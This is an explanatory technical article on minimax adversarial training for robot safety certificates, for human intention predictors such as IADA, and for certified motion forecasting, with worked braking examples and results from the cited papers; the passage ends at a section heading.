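# Adversarial minimax training for robot safety certificates and human motion prediction

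## What a safety certificate is, and what minimax training adds

A safety certificate is a function of a robot's state. If the function meets certain conditions everywhere they are required, the robot can stay safe. Control engineers long designed these functions by hand, and since the late 2010s they have also trained neural networks to serve as certificates. Minimax training is one way to do this. An algorithm searches for the case that the current network handles worst, changes the network's parameters to handle that case better, and repeats. Researchers call this training adversarial because the search works against the network. They have also used it to train models that predict what a person near a robot will do, and to train a robot's control policy together with its certificate.

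The typical setting is a workbench that a robot arm shares with a person. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm*, argue that existing industrial robots for such work guarantee only intrinsic safety, meaning that a collision does less harm. Interactive safety means avoiding the collision. To do this, a robot has to change its motion as it moves, within the limits of its motors, and it needs a test of which states it can still keep safe.

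### The robot, the person and the safe set

The state x contains everything in the scene that affects what happens next: the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the position and velocity of the worker's hand. The robot chooses the control u, such as its motor torques, from the set U that its actuators allow. The dynamics give the rate at which the state changes. Most work on certificates assumes that they have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the drift with no control and g is the effect of the control. Anything else that affects the state is a disturbance, including the person's movements and errors in the model.

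A safety specification defines which states the user accepts at a given instant. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, write it as a function ρ with ρ(x) ≤ 0 at acceptable states, and call those states the allowable set. A robot in an allowable state can still be moving too fast to stay in the allowable set. The safe set is therefore usually smaller, because from each of its states some allowed control must keep the robot inside the safe set. A certificate has to establish that the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in it never leaves it.

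A safety index φ assigns each state a number that is zero or negative inside the safe set and positive outside it. Control theorists often compare this number to energy, where low energy means safe. Barrier functions serve the same purpose under another name. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) use the same sign convention in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the neural versions, and warn that some of the literature reverses it.

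### Why distance alone is not a certificate

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a stationary worker. It approaches at a speed v of at most 2 m/s and can brake at up to 4 m/s². The obvious candidate for a safety index is the specification itself, φ = 0.5 − d, where d is the distance in metres.

At d = 0.8 m and v = 2 m/s, the index is −0.3, so the distance rule classifies the state as safe. But stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 4) metres, which is 0.5 m at the top speed of 2 m/s. Even if the robot immediately brakes as hard as it can, it stops 0.3 m from the worker, much closer than the limit allows, and no other control would have done better.

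An index that works has to include the stopping distance:

φ = 0.5 + v²/8 − d

The certificate equals 0.2 at the state above, so that state is already outside the safe set. At top speed the robot must start braking 1.0 m from the worker, but at 1 m/s it can wait until it is 0.625 m away.

In general φ has to meet two conditions. Every state with φ ≤ 0 must satisfy the specification. And at every state on the boundary, where φ = 0, the robot must have some control within its limits that keeps φ from rising:

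min over u in U of φ̇(x, u) ≤ 0

Here φ̇ is the rate of change of φ. For the corrected index, φ̇ = v(1 − b/4), where b is the braking the robot applies, so full braking brings it to zero. For the distance rule, φ̇ = v regardless of braking, because braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only later. At d = 0.5 m and v = 2 m/s, the distance index therefore rises at 2 m/s and no control can prevent this, so the state is a counterexample. Input saturation occurs when no control within the actuator limits satisfies the condition, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

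A safety filter applies a certificate that meets both conditions. A separate task controller proposes an action, and the filter allows it unless it would violate the condition on φ, in which case the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies the condition. With dynamics of the form above, φ̇ is linear in the control apart from a constant term, so finding the nearest action is a quadratic program, which the robot can solve at every control step. *Robot Safe Interaction System* (2018) describes an arrangement of this kind for industrial robots, with a long-term planner for efficiency and a short-term planner that keeps the robot safe in real time.

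Filters differ in how early they act. One that enforces the condition only at the boundary would not intervene with the example robot at 1.5 m and 2 m/s, but at 1.0 m would allow only full braking. Barrier-function methods usually impose a stricter condition at every state, φ̇ ≤ −α(φ), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(φ) = φ, the same robot would already have to brake at 3 m/s² at 1.5 m. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, compared the two approaches on a simulated ball, a wheeled vehicle and two robot arms, with human models that reacted to the robot and ones that did not. The safe set algorithm, which acts only once φ reaches zero, intervened less often but more sharply than the barrier method. Both did better than the older methods in the comparison, but neither was best in every case.

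### The minimax problem

The braking index took one line to derive because the stopping distance has a formula. For a drone that balances a pendulum, or an arm with many joints, the designer usually has no such formula and must search for φ.

For example, suppose the designer knew only that speed ought to count, and wrote φ = 0.5 + kv² − d without choosing k. At a boundary state, the lowest rate of change that full braking can achieve is v(1 − 8k). With k = 0 the index is the distance rule again, and the worst boundary state is at top speed, where φ rises at 2 m/s. The inner loop finds that state with k fixed, and the outer loop then raises k. At k = 0.125 the worst value reaches zero, and no counterexample remains. Larger values of k also pass, but k = 0.5 would make the robot brake from 2.5 m away. The worst case alone gives no reason to prefer the smaller k, so a practical method also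 needs to reward a large safe set.

Written generally, the problem is

min over θ of max over x of L(θ, x)

where θ stands for the parameters under training, x for the case that the search can vary, and L for a loss that is high where the model does badly. What these letters mean depends on what the model is.

| Learned object | θ | x | L(θ, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of human behaviour | Weights of the prediction network | An observed motion with a small change added | Error of the prediction against the correct label |
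| Safety certificate | Parameters of φ | A state on the boundary of the safe set | Lowest φ̇ that any allowed control achieves |
| Policy with its certificate | Weights of the policy and parameters of φ | A state the robot can reach | φ̇ under the control that the policy chooses |

The search looks for the state with the highest loss, but the loss at each state is itself a minimum over the available controls, because a certificate requires only that one safe control exist. When a policy is also trained, the control it chooses replaces the best one in the loss, so a state can fail because the policy is poor even though the certificate φ is sound.

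Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University put these three applications under one minimax framework in her keynote *New adversarial ML applications on safety-critical human-robot systems*. She gave it remotely on 22 July 2022 at *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. In the framework described in the abstract, an inner loop computes worst-case performance and an outer loop improves it by updating the network's parameters. The abstract names no papers, but work from 2021 and 2022 fits each application. *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction* (2021) uses a procedure called IADA to train a predictor on inputs near its decision boundary. Liu, Liu and Dolan train a certificate with a learner-critic algorithm, in which the critic is the inner loop. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) uses a method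 called FAC-SIS to learn the certificate and the policy at the same time. FAC-SIS fits the framework less closely, because its certificate loss depends on whether energy increases occur and not only on the largest one.

### Worst case, average case and GANs

Ordinary training minimises an average. For certificates, Dawson and colleagues describe this as sampling many states at random, measuring how much each violates the certificate's conditions, and averaging the violations. In one of their examples, a satellite must not get too close to another satellite or too far from it. They train a network on 100,000 sampled states with three penalties, which apply when the index is positive at a state labelled safe, when it is negative at a state labelled unsafe, and when the filter's quadratic program has to relax its constraint to find a solution.

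Such an average can be tiny even when the certificate fails in part of the state space. If φ rises at 2 m/s at one sampled boundary state in 10,000 and meets its condition at all the others, the average violation is 0.0002 m/s and the maximum is 2 m/s. Meeting the condition at the other 9,999 states doesn't protect a robot that reaches the bad one. The bad states are often the ones that matter, because a task controller that prioritizes speed tends to push the robot toward the edge of the safe set.

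Minimax training focuses on the worst states that a search finds, but it does not prove that the certificate is valid. Dawson and colleagues stress that zero loss on the sampled states is only statistical evidence of validity, and the same caution applies to a search. The search may miss the true worst state, so the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If it finds no counterexample, either none exists or the search missed it. Distinguishing these two cases requires verification, a mathematical proof over a whole region.

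Minimax training is sometimes confused with generative adversarial networks (GANs) because the names are similar and both train by a contest. In a GAN, one network produces synthetic samples, such as images, while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The aim is a generator that produces realistic samples. In minimax training for robot safety, the adversary produces failures, which are useful only for the next update. The adversary does not have to be a network. Liu, Liu and Dolan search by taking gradient steps on the state itself, projecting it back to the boundary of the safe set as they go.

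### Where the method comes from

The safety index comes from robot control. Wei and Liu showed that four established methods (potential fields, sliding mode control, the safe set algorithm and barrier functions) all choose controls that keep an energy function low, and differ mainly in when and how strongly they act. Their common framework assumed unlimited control, which removes much of the difficulty in the braking example, since a robot with unlimited brakes can stop anywhere.

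The safe set algorithm goes back to Liu's doctoral work with Masayoshi Tomizuka, particularly their 2014 paper *Control in a Safe Set*, according to the *Research Overview* of the Intelligent Control Lab, which Liu leads. A follow-up, *Safe Exploration* (2015), observed that the algorithm ignored how the robot's uncertainty about a person changes during an interaction, and proposed estimating that uncertainty online. Barrier functions for control originated separately in adaptive cruise control, according to *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), and engineers have since applied them to drones and walking robots. Cruise control resembles the braking example, with a car ahead in place of the worker.

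Dawson and colleagues trace the idea of a neural certificate to 1994, but find few demonstrations before 2018, and the early ones involved small systems. Those certificates were mostly Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles at a chosen point but not that it avoids unsafe states. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, alternating between updating the networks and using a logic solver to find states where the conditions failed. This method already had an inner and an outer loop, with a solver in place of gradient search. Control theory had an even older worst-case method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between the controller and an adversary and computes the answer over the whole state space. Liu, Liu and Dolan wrote in 2022 that it typically could not scale past six or seven state dimensions, and they gave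 up its formal guarantee to handle ten.

The main drawback of the neural approach is the loss of guarantees. The Intelligent Control Lab says its earlier indices, which used a simple formula with a few adjustable coefficients, had strong guarantees but could make the robot overcautious. Its neural index is less cautious but, by the lab's own account, has no guarantee. A 2026 survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, still lists as an important challenge that learned certificates may lack the properties they are supposed to have.

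The minimax formula in its modern form comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to train them on

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its label, and S the set of changes δ that the adversary may make. They credited the general form to the statistician Abraham Wald. Their inner loop starts from a random allowed change and takes repeated steps that raise the loss, returning to S whenever a step leaves it. The inner problem has many local maxima, so this could easily have failed. To see whether it did, they ran the search from 100,000 starting points for each of five images, and found that the final losses lay close together with no extreme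 outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using gradients would do little better, while granting that much worse isolated cases might exist.

For an image classifier, the minimax formula still averages over the data and takes the worst case only near each recorded image. A certificate must satisfy the condition at every state on the boundary, recorded or not. This condition needs no human labels, because the dynamics determine whether φ can be kept from rising. A predictor of human intention resembles the classifier, because its training data are recorded motions. If the search alters a motion enough, the person in it may be doing something else, and no equation determines whether the old label still applies. IADA therefore has human experts check the altered examples before training on them.

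## Training human intention predictors on their hardest inputs

An intention predictor takes a short stretch of a person's recorded motion and labels what the person is doing. In *IADA*, Liu and Liu (2021) trained one for a worker who builds small objects from Lego pieces at a desk. It took the path of both wrists over the previous 0.3 seconds and returned one of four labels: reaching for a piece, retrieving it, assembling, or abnormal. A robot at the same desk could use the label to plan ahead, for example by staying away from the loose pieces while the worker reaches for one.

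Recordings for training intention predictors are scarce because people differ in habits, build and skill, and recording all of them at every task would cost too much. Sensor noise also shifts each recorded path slightly from the real one, and a network trained on few shifted paths may mislabel them. Adversarial training seems like a natural remedy because it trains the network on altered copies of existing recordings.

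### When a small change alters the intention

The usual training objective is the one from image classification, with a specific limit on the changes that the inner loop may make:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a recorded path, y is its label, and δ is the change made to the path. The L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the inner loop may move every coordinate of every wrist position by up to ε. The label y stays the same for every δ.

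For images, the fixed label rarely causes trouble, since a slight change to each pixel does not turn a 3 into an 8. But small changes to the coordinates of a wrist path can change the movement they describe. Suppose ε is 2 cm and the worker's hand is still while she presses two pieces together. The inner loop can shift the first recorded position 2 cm away from the loose pieces and the last one 2 cm toward them, with even steps in between. No coordinate has changed by more than 2 cm, but the hand now appears to move 4 cm toward the loose pieces in 0.3 seconds, or about 13 cm/s, which looks like the start of a reach. Standard adversarial training would still label the path as assembling and penalise the network for predicting "reaching".

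Liu and Liu call an altered input a true adversary if it changes the network's label while the correct label stays the same, and a false adversary if the correct label changes too. An assembling path with a little jitter that makes the network label it "reaching" is a true adversary, and the drifting path above is a false one. Ruixuan Liu's master's thesis on the same recordings, *Data-Efficient Behavior Prediction for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), shows examples of both from actual training. The true adversaries stay close to the recorded path and keep its pattern of motion. In one of the false ones, the worker was assembling, but the altered wrist path travels so much further that the expert labelled it as reaching.

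In *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Changliu Liu (2023) asks whether an intention predictor should return the same label after any small change to any human trajectory. It should not do so near the moment when one activity turns into another, because the correct label changes there.

### How IADA finds and labels hard inputs

IADA stands for iterative adversarial data augmentation. It replaces both the search and the fixed label of standard adversarial training. For a recorded path x₀, the inner loop solves

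min over x′ of ‖x₀ − x′‖∞, subject to ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x₀)

where f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. The solution is the closest input at which the label changes, which lies on the network's decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with another. Liu and Liu reason that the less it takes to change the label, the more confused the network is about that recording. They also argue that a search for the highest loss is too aggressive, and they build on earlier work that trained on "friendly" adversaries, which are misclassified inputs with a low loss.

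A one-dimensional example shows why the closest label-changing input is a better choice than the input with the highest loss. Suppose a recording of assembling sits at 0, the worker's activity changes to reaching at 0.03, and ε is 0.05. If the network's boundary is too close, at 0.01, a search for the highest loss will usually end at 0.05, where the probability it assigns to reaching is highest. Reaching is the correct label there, so training the network to output "assembling" makes it worse. The closest label-changing input is at 0.01, where the worker is still assembling, so training on it correctly pushes the boundary outward.

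But the closest input can also be a false adversary. If the network's boundary is too far out, at 0.04, the search stops at a point where the worker is actually reaching. Retraining with the old label would push the boundary out further, while retraining with the correct label pulls it back toward 0.03. IADA therefore needs someone to supply correct labels, which let it learn from both kinds of adversary.

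Liu and Liu solved the inner problem with MIPVerify, a network verifier that rewrites a small network as a mixed-integer linear program and finds the exact closest input that changes the label. If no such input exists within ε, MIPVerify proves it, which a gradient search cannot do.

A component called the scheduler then sends the sample to an expert for labeling if it is further than a threshold distance d from the recording it came from, or if a separate group of networks classifies it as something a person could make sense of. A path that no human arm could follow should fail the second test. If neither condition holds, the sample keeps the recording's label. A smaller d means more work for the expert and fewer wrong labels.

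IADA keeps two sets of data. Samples that an expert has labeled join the permanent training set. The rest keep their original labels and go into a temporary set, which the algorithm empties before each new round of searching to limit the harm from wrong labels. Paths that the expert finds too ambiguous to label also go into the temporary set, so they are still used for one round of training under labels the expert did not confirm.

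The outer loop is ordinary training on both sets together. In the next round, the samples that the expert labelled become starting points for further searches. The algorithm starts with the original recordings, then moves to samples one step away from them, and at each level it takes the ones whose label changes most easily. Standard adversarial training stays within ε of the recordings, but IADA can reach inputs much further away by taking several such steps, with a person checking each one.

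### How far this is from minimax training

Changliu Liu's 2022 keynote placed intention prediction under the minimax framework, but IADA fits it only loosely because its inner loop minimises a distance rather than maximising the loss. At the boundary between two labels, a two-class network gives each label a probability of one half, so the usual cross-entropy loss is ln 2, about 0.69, whichever label is correct. Elsewhere within ε, the loss can be many times higher. A low training loss in IADA is therefore no evidence of a low worst-case loss.

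The outer loop also differs in that it minimises an average over a data set that grows during training, and a person can change the labels. According to Liu and Liu, IADA becomes adversarial training with an unusual inner objective if the scheduler never calls the expert, and a form of data augmentation if it always does. The latter is similar to imitation learning methods that repeatedly ask an expert to label the situations a learner gets into. IADA keeps only the minimax alternation between a search for the model's weakest points and an update that repairs them. Changliu Liu describes the method as trying to fit the decision boundary well, not to make every data point robust.

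Liu and Liu also expect the added samples to converge to the true boundary and eventually cover it, but they left the proof for future work. The claim is plausible for points on a plane, but an input made of ten positions of two wrists has dozens of coordinates, and covering a boundary in that space would take far more labels.

### Accuracy on human motion

The camera recordings, made at about 30 frames per second, show three people each building five Lego objects three times. For the classification experiment, Liu and Liu used only one person's three trials of one task, training on the first two and testing on the third. The network had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and ε was 0.05.

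The experiments compared IADA with regular training and with COAP (convex outer adversarial polytope), a robust training method from 2018. COAP constructs a larger convex region that contains every output the network could produce under the allowed input changes, and trains on the worst point in that region. The loss at that point is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. But COAP keeps the original label for every altered input, so it doesn't distinguish true adversaries from false ones.

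Changliu Liu's 2023 slides reproduce an earlier draft of the paper that has a different baseline, ILP, which is adversarial training without an expert and so also keeps the original labels. The draft's figures for regular training and IADA match the published ones, so all four methods can be compared.

| Epochs | Regular | ILP, original labels | COAP | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.99% | 82.53% | 77.94% | 82.53% |
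| 1,000 | 85.92% | 81.99% | 77.95% | 85.48% |
| 2,000 | 85.26% | 84.06% | 81.66% | 88.75% |
| 3,000 | 82.97% | 82.31% | 83.95% | 89.52% |
| 4,000 | 82.86% | 68.56% | 83.95% | 90.83% |
| 5,000 | 81.55% | 58.52% | 83.95% | 92.03% |

After 5,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, IADA is 10.5 percentage points ahead of regular training and 8 ahead of COAP. (The abstract of Liu and Liu's paper puts the gain over regular training at 10.85%. The figures in the table give 10.48 points, or a relative gain of 12.85%, and relative gains are what the abstract reports for its other two tasks.)

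The comparison at 5,000 epochs overstates IADA's advantage. Regular training peaked at 85.92% after 1,000 epochs, then got worse as the network overfitted two short recordings. Anyone monitoring accuracy on held-out data would have stopped there, leaving a gap of about 6 points to IADA's result at 5,000 epochs. IADA was slightly behind at 1,000 epochs but kept improving, presumably because new labelled samples kept arriving.

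The ILP column is the most informative. After ILP had added many adversaries under their original labels, its accuracy fell to 58.52%, far below regular training. The draft attributes this to wrong labels, and notes that the same method helped on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where a small change rarely turns one digit into another. The comparison with IADA is not perfectly controlled, because IADA also searches outward from its new samples, but a 33-point difference is hard to explain if the labels did not matter.

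The assembly results do not show how much of IADA's gain comes from choosing good samples and how much from having more labelled data. Liu and Liu separated the two effects on an artificial task, where the network had to tell a rectangle and two circles from their background, given 500 labelled points. After 50,000 epochs, regular training reached 97.78% accuracy, and IADA reached 99.51% after adding about 5,000 points. Regular training with the same number of extra points, chosen at random, reached 98.99%. Random points thus gave about 70% of IADA's improvement, although IADA's remaining error was about half that of training with random points. A program supplied the correct labels in this test, so the "expert" made no mistakes.

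IADA did better when the data were both scarce and unbalanced. In another version of the artificial task, Ruixuan Liu gave the networks 450 points from the background and only 50 from the three shapes, all from one half of each shape. Regular training and COAP reached about 93%. IADA reached 99.33% because it searched outward from the known halves and collected labels along the way. Recordings of human motion probably have similar gaps, with whole ways of moving missing. But the assembly test could not show whether IADA fills them, since the same person performed the same task in training and testing.

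COAP's results depend on ε, the size of the change it has to allow for. It failed on the artificial task at ε = 0.1, so Liu and Liu reduced its ε to 0.01. They explain that COAP's bound is too loose and includes too many false adversaries.

### Robustness and cost

Accuracy on a recorded trial doesn't measure robustness to altered inputs. Liu and Liu measured robustness directly on MNIST by finding the smallest change to each test image that alters a correct label, assigning a value of 0 to images the model already got wrong, and taking the average. With 3,000 training images, the average was 0.0149 for IADA, 0.0139 for COAP and 0.0072 for regular training. The headline claim that IADA improves the bound by 107.4% comes from these results. Across six settings of data size and training length, however, COAP had the larger average in four, while IADA had the highest accuracy in all six. COAP's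 larger averages are expected because it trains for a large margin.

For the assembly predictor, Ruixuan Liu turned the same distance into a confidence score. The score is the probability that sensor noise with standard deviation σ stays within ±δ, where δ is the smallest change that alters the label. With σ = 0.0167, a label that survives any change up to 0.05 scores 99.7%, and one that survives only up to 0.0167 scores 68%. The regular network gave many wrong answers with high confidence. COAP gave high scores to nearly all its answers, right or wrong, so its scores were useless for spotting errors. Because wrong labels can be as robust as right ones, robustness should not be treated as a goal in itself. IADA made fewer errors, and they tended to score lower.

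IADA took about 5 to 7 times as long to train as the other methods on the artificial task, 20 times as long on MNIST and 100 times as long on intention prediction. The last two comparisons are somewhat unfair to IADA, because it had to pass data between programs in two languages. But Liu and Liu expect training time to rise further with larger networks. The verifier and the expert together took more than 85% of the training time on MNIST and intention prediction, and the verifier took more of it than the expert.

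The expert's work is also difficult. A much smaller share of the adversaries were true ones in the motion task than in MNIST, so more of them needed checking. Some had no clear meaning, and Ruixuan Liu concedes that the labelling is subjective. The expert saw each altered path drawn over an image from a camera looking down at the desk, and so could not see how high the hand was.

### The objection from robot learning

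In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial training makes robots behave worse in ways that average accuracy does not show. They distinguish three patterns of error. A transient error is an isolated wrong output among correct ones. A systematic error affects every input. A conditional error affects only one kind of input, such as scans recorded while the robot drives forward.

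To study these patterns, Lechner and colleagues generalised the method. The designer specifies regions of the input space and a correct output for each. Training then minimises the average loss on the recorded data plus a weight λ times the average of the regions' worst losses. If the regions are small neighbourhoods of the recorded inputs, this is the same as adversarial training. Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected loss will be at least as high outside the regions as inside. They assume that training runs until the worst loss in every region is below a threshold while the total training loss stays above it, so the remaining errors must be outside the regions. The theorem does not establish that there are more errors than regular training would produce, so the paper relies on experiments for that claim.

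The robot in the experiments follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network detects hand gestures that tell the robot to start or stop following, and another turns laser range scans into motor commands. Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network with no perturbation, then with colour changes of up to 1 and up to 2 steps on a 256-step scale. It misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively over seven test scenarios.

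The laser network was trained not to drive the robot forward in specified regions where an object is less than 20 cm away, using a method that mathematically bounds the worst case. The regularly trained network completed all seven scenarios, while networks trained under three increasingly strict specifications completed five, four and none. Manipulated inputs could make the regular network drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead, but not the others. The test covered only seven scenarios with one robot, but the decline in completed scenarios was steep and consistent.

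Liu and Liu instead attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to mixing true and false adversaries, which expert labels would fix. The collapse of ILP supports this explanation for wrist motion. It does not refute Lechner and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that the label of each region always agrees with the correct label of any data inside it. This assumption rules out false adversaries, and the problem remains. The gesture network is a practical example. No person can see a change of 2 steps in 256, so the changes did not alter the gesture, and an expert would have confirmed the original labels. The network still misclassified nine times as many gestures.

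IADA may also avoid the problem because it never requires the loss to be low throughout a region, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its accuracy on the assembly trial rose, whereas standard adversarial training would have been expected to lower it. It is unknown whether its errors form a harmful pattern. The test trial contained roughly 900 predictions, so at 92% accuracy about 70 were wrong. A robot can smooth out scattered errors by taking a vote over neighbouring frames, but if most of the errors come at the start of a reach, the robot will be wrong when it should be getting out of the way. Liu and Liu published accuracies and did not connect the predictor to a robot, so their results do not show which pattern the errors follow.

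A follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), tested whether five newer techniques had closed the gap, using 456 trained models across three robot applications. The techniques improved robustness, but the accuracy lost to adversarial training still outweighed their benefit by an order of magnitude. Combinations of several techniques worked best. Intention prediction with expert labels is not obviously a worse candidate for such a combination than the methods tested, but these results don't show that it would avoid the trade-off.

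### Forecasts of where a person will move

An intention label helps a robot choose a plan, but to keep a safe distance, the robot also needs a forecast of where the person's hand or body will be, and the safety certificate has to account for the error in that forecast. IADA searches for the nearest input that changes the label. This search does not work for forecasts, because they consist of coordinates and have no decision boundary. Liu and Liu mention extending IADA to such problems only as future work.

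In the same thesis, Ruixuan Liu used a different approach to forecasting. A recurrent network predicts the wrist's path, a geometric model of the arm estimates the elbow's position, and a modified Kalman filter corrects the prediction model as new measurements arrive. For a person who was not in the training data, this method kept the error under 4 cm for forecasts of up to two seconds, at least 70% lower than with methods that did not adapt. The correction happens while the robot is running and involves no adversary.

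Forecasters do have worst cases, though. In *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked four models that forecast whole-body poses, using three data sets. Their attack searches for input changes that raise the forecast error while keeping the change to each coordinate within an L∞ limit. It also penalizes changes in bone length and joint speed, since an altered skeleton can look wrong even when each coordinate has barely moved. Even at the smallest perturbation they tried, the forecast error rose by 22% to 295%, depending on the model.

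False adversaries are a milder problem here. Duan and colleagues measure error against the recorded future, but a person whose hand had moved slightly differently might have ended up somewhere slightly different. The penalty on joint speed limits this problem, and a small change in the past will often justify only a small change in the future, which is much less likely to explain an error that nearly quadruples. They also found that the altered motions look almost identical to the originals in still images but are easier to notice when animated.

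Several groups have since proposed defences for trajectory predictors. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) calls most of these heuristic, meaning that a stronger attack might still defeat them, and offers a guarantee instead. Its method, randomized smoothing, needs no inner loop. It makes 100 copies of the observed path with random Gaussian noise added, filters out some of the noise, runs an already trained predictor on each copy and returns the median prediction.

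The guarantee comes from the noise. If the observed path changes by at most R in total, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by at most R, and it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. The median forecast therefore cannot move outside the range between two percentiles of the original forecasts:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. More noise brings the percentiles closer together and makes the bound tighter, but it also blurs the forecast, so accuracy and robustness trade off here too.

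R limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is stricter than an L∞ limit of the same size. In the experiments, the observed path had nine positions with two coordinates each, so a limit of 0.1 m allows an error of only 2.4 cm per coordinate if the change is spread evenly.

Bahari and colleagues applied smoothing to three predictors of pedestrian movement, with little loss of accuracy. For EqMotion, the most accurate of the three, smoothing raised the average error at the end of a 4.8-second forecast from 1.12 m to 1.14 m. Its certified error, which is measured at the worst point in the guaranteed range, was 2.07 m. D-Pool was the least accurate of the smoothed predictors but had the lowest certified error, at 2.0 m. In one scene, an attack moved the original EqMotion forecast by more than 2 m, while the smoothed forecast stayed inside its guaranteed range. The whole calculation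 took less than 0.1 seconds on a graphics card.

Smoothing gives a stronger result than a search can, because it bounds the worst case from above, apart from the sampling error from estimating percentiles with 100 copies. The bound limits how far the forecast can move when the measurements are slightly wrong, but it does not guarantee that the person will walk where the forecast puts them. For models that predict several possible futures, the certified range applies to whichever one turns out closest to the truth, and a robot cannot know in advance which one that is.

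The ranges are also wide for a robot moving among people. In 49% to 57% of test cases, depending on the predictor, at least one neighbouring pedestrian was inside the certified range around the forecast. The forecasts alone collided with a neighbour's actual path in about 10% of cases.

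## Learning a certificate that respects the robot's actuator limits

A forecast of where a worker's hand will be is useful only if the robot's motors are strong enough to act on it in time. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses an unstable system with one state variable to show that input limits can make it impossible to stay within the acceptable states. Suppose, for example, that ẋ = x + u, with the input u limited to between −1 and 1, and that the user accepts states between −2 and 2. At x = 2 the state grows at a rate of at least 1 whatever the controller does, so it leaves the acceptable set. But the controller can hold the state between −1 and 1, because at x = 1 an input of −1 cancels the drift.

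Finding the smaller set takes one line of arithmetic here. For a flying robot with ten state variables, Liu, Liu and Dolan trained a neural network to find it.

### The saturation risk

To measure how severe input saturation is at a boundary state, Liu, Liu and Dolan define the saturation risk

L(θ, x) = min over u in U of φ̇(x, u)

If the risk is zero or negative, at least one allowed control keeps φ from rising. If it is positive, the state saturates, and the risk is the rate at which φ rises even under the best control available. Training looks for a certificate with no positive risk anywhere on its boundary by solving

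min over θ of max over boundary states x of min over u in U of φ̇(x, u)

In the innermost minimum, the robot chooses its control knowing its state. The maximum finds the boundary state where the best control does worst. If the control were chosen before the state, a single motor setting would have to work at every boundary state, but a drone tipping left needs a different correction from one tipping right. If the search used the worst control instead of the best, almost every certificate would fail, because a robot at the edge of its safe set can usually leave it by accelerating.

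The search needs the innermost minimum at every state it visits. This minimum is quick to compute when the dynamics have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, because φ̇ is then linear in u apart from a constant term. Liu, Liu and Dolan also assume that U is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at a vertex, or corner, so the algorithm evaluates φ̇ at each vertex and keeps the smallest value. For a robot that can only brake or accelerate along a line, U has two vertices, full braking and full acceleration. For a drone with four rotors, each running anywhere between off and full power, it has 16. The resulting formula has a gradient except where two vertices tie, so both loops can use ordinary gradient steps.

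### One training step for the braking robot

The braking robot from the earlier example must stay 0.5 m from a stationary worker, approaches at up to 2 m/s and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Suppose that the designer now makes the index linear in the closing speed v:

φ = 0.5 − d + k·v

The distance d shrinks at rate v, and full braking reduces v at 4 m/s², so the saturation risk is v − 4k.

Training starts at k = 0.2. The inner loop holds k fixed and finds the speed with the highest risk, which is the top speed of 2 m/s. The risk there is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so φ rises at 1.2 m/s even under full braking. At that speed the boundary is 0.9 m from the worker and the robot needs 0.5 m to stop, so a robot that brakes at the boundary would stop 0.4 m from the worker, which is too close to be safe.

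The outer loop then holds the state fixed and changes k. The gradient of the risk with respect to k is −4, so a descent step of size 0.1 moves k from 0.2 to 0.6. The worst risk is now 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and no boundary state saturates.

The new certificate is overcautious, however. It requires 1.7 m at top speed, while braking requires only 1.0 m. The gradient step overshot k = 0.5, which would have been enough and would have required 1.5 m, so the overshoot accounts for 0.2 m of the excess. The other 0.5 m comes from the certificate's linear form. Full braking lowers k·v at the same rate at every speed, so a k large enough for the top speed is too large for all lower speeds.

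| Index | Distance required at 2 m/s | Worst saturation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, k = 0.2 | 0.9 m | 1.2 |
| Linear, k = 0.25 | 1.0 m | 1.0 |
| Linear, k = 0.5 | 1.5 m | 0 |
| Linear, k = 0.6 | 1.7 m | −0.4 |
| 0.5 + v²/8 − d | 1.0 m | 0 |

With k = 0.25, the index requires exactly the distance the robot needs at top speed and more than it needs at lower speeds. The robot can stop in time from every state in the safe set, yet the certificate fails. If the robot starts at 1.0 m and 2 m/s and brakes fully, φ climbs to 0.125 before it falls back to zero, so the robot leaves the safe set even though it stops in time. A set of only recoverable states is therefore not always forward invariant. Likewise, a positive saturation risk means that the certificate no longer rules out a collision, though one may not occur.

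### A network that can only shrink the allowed set

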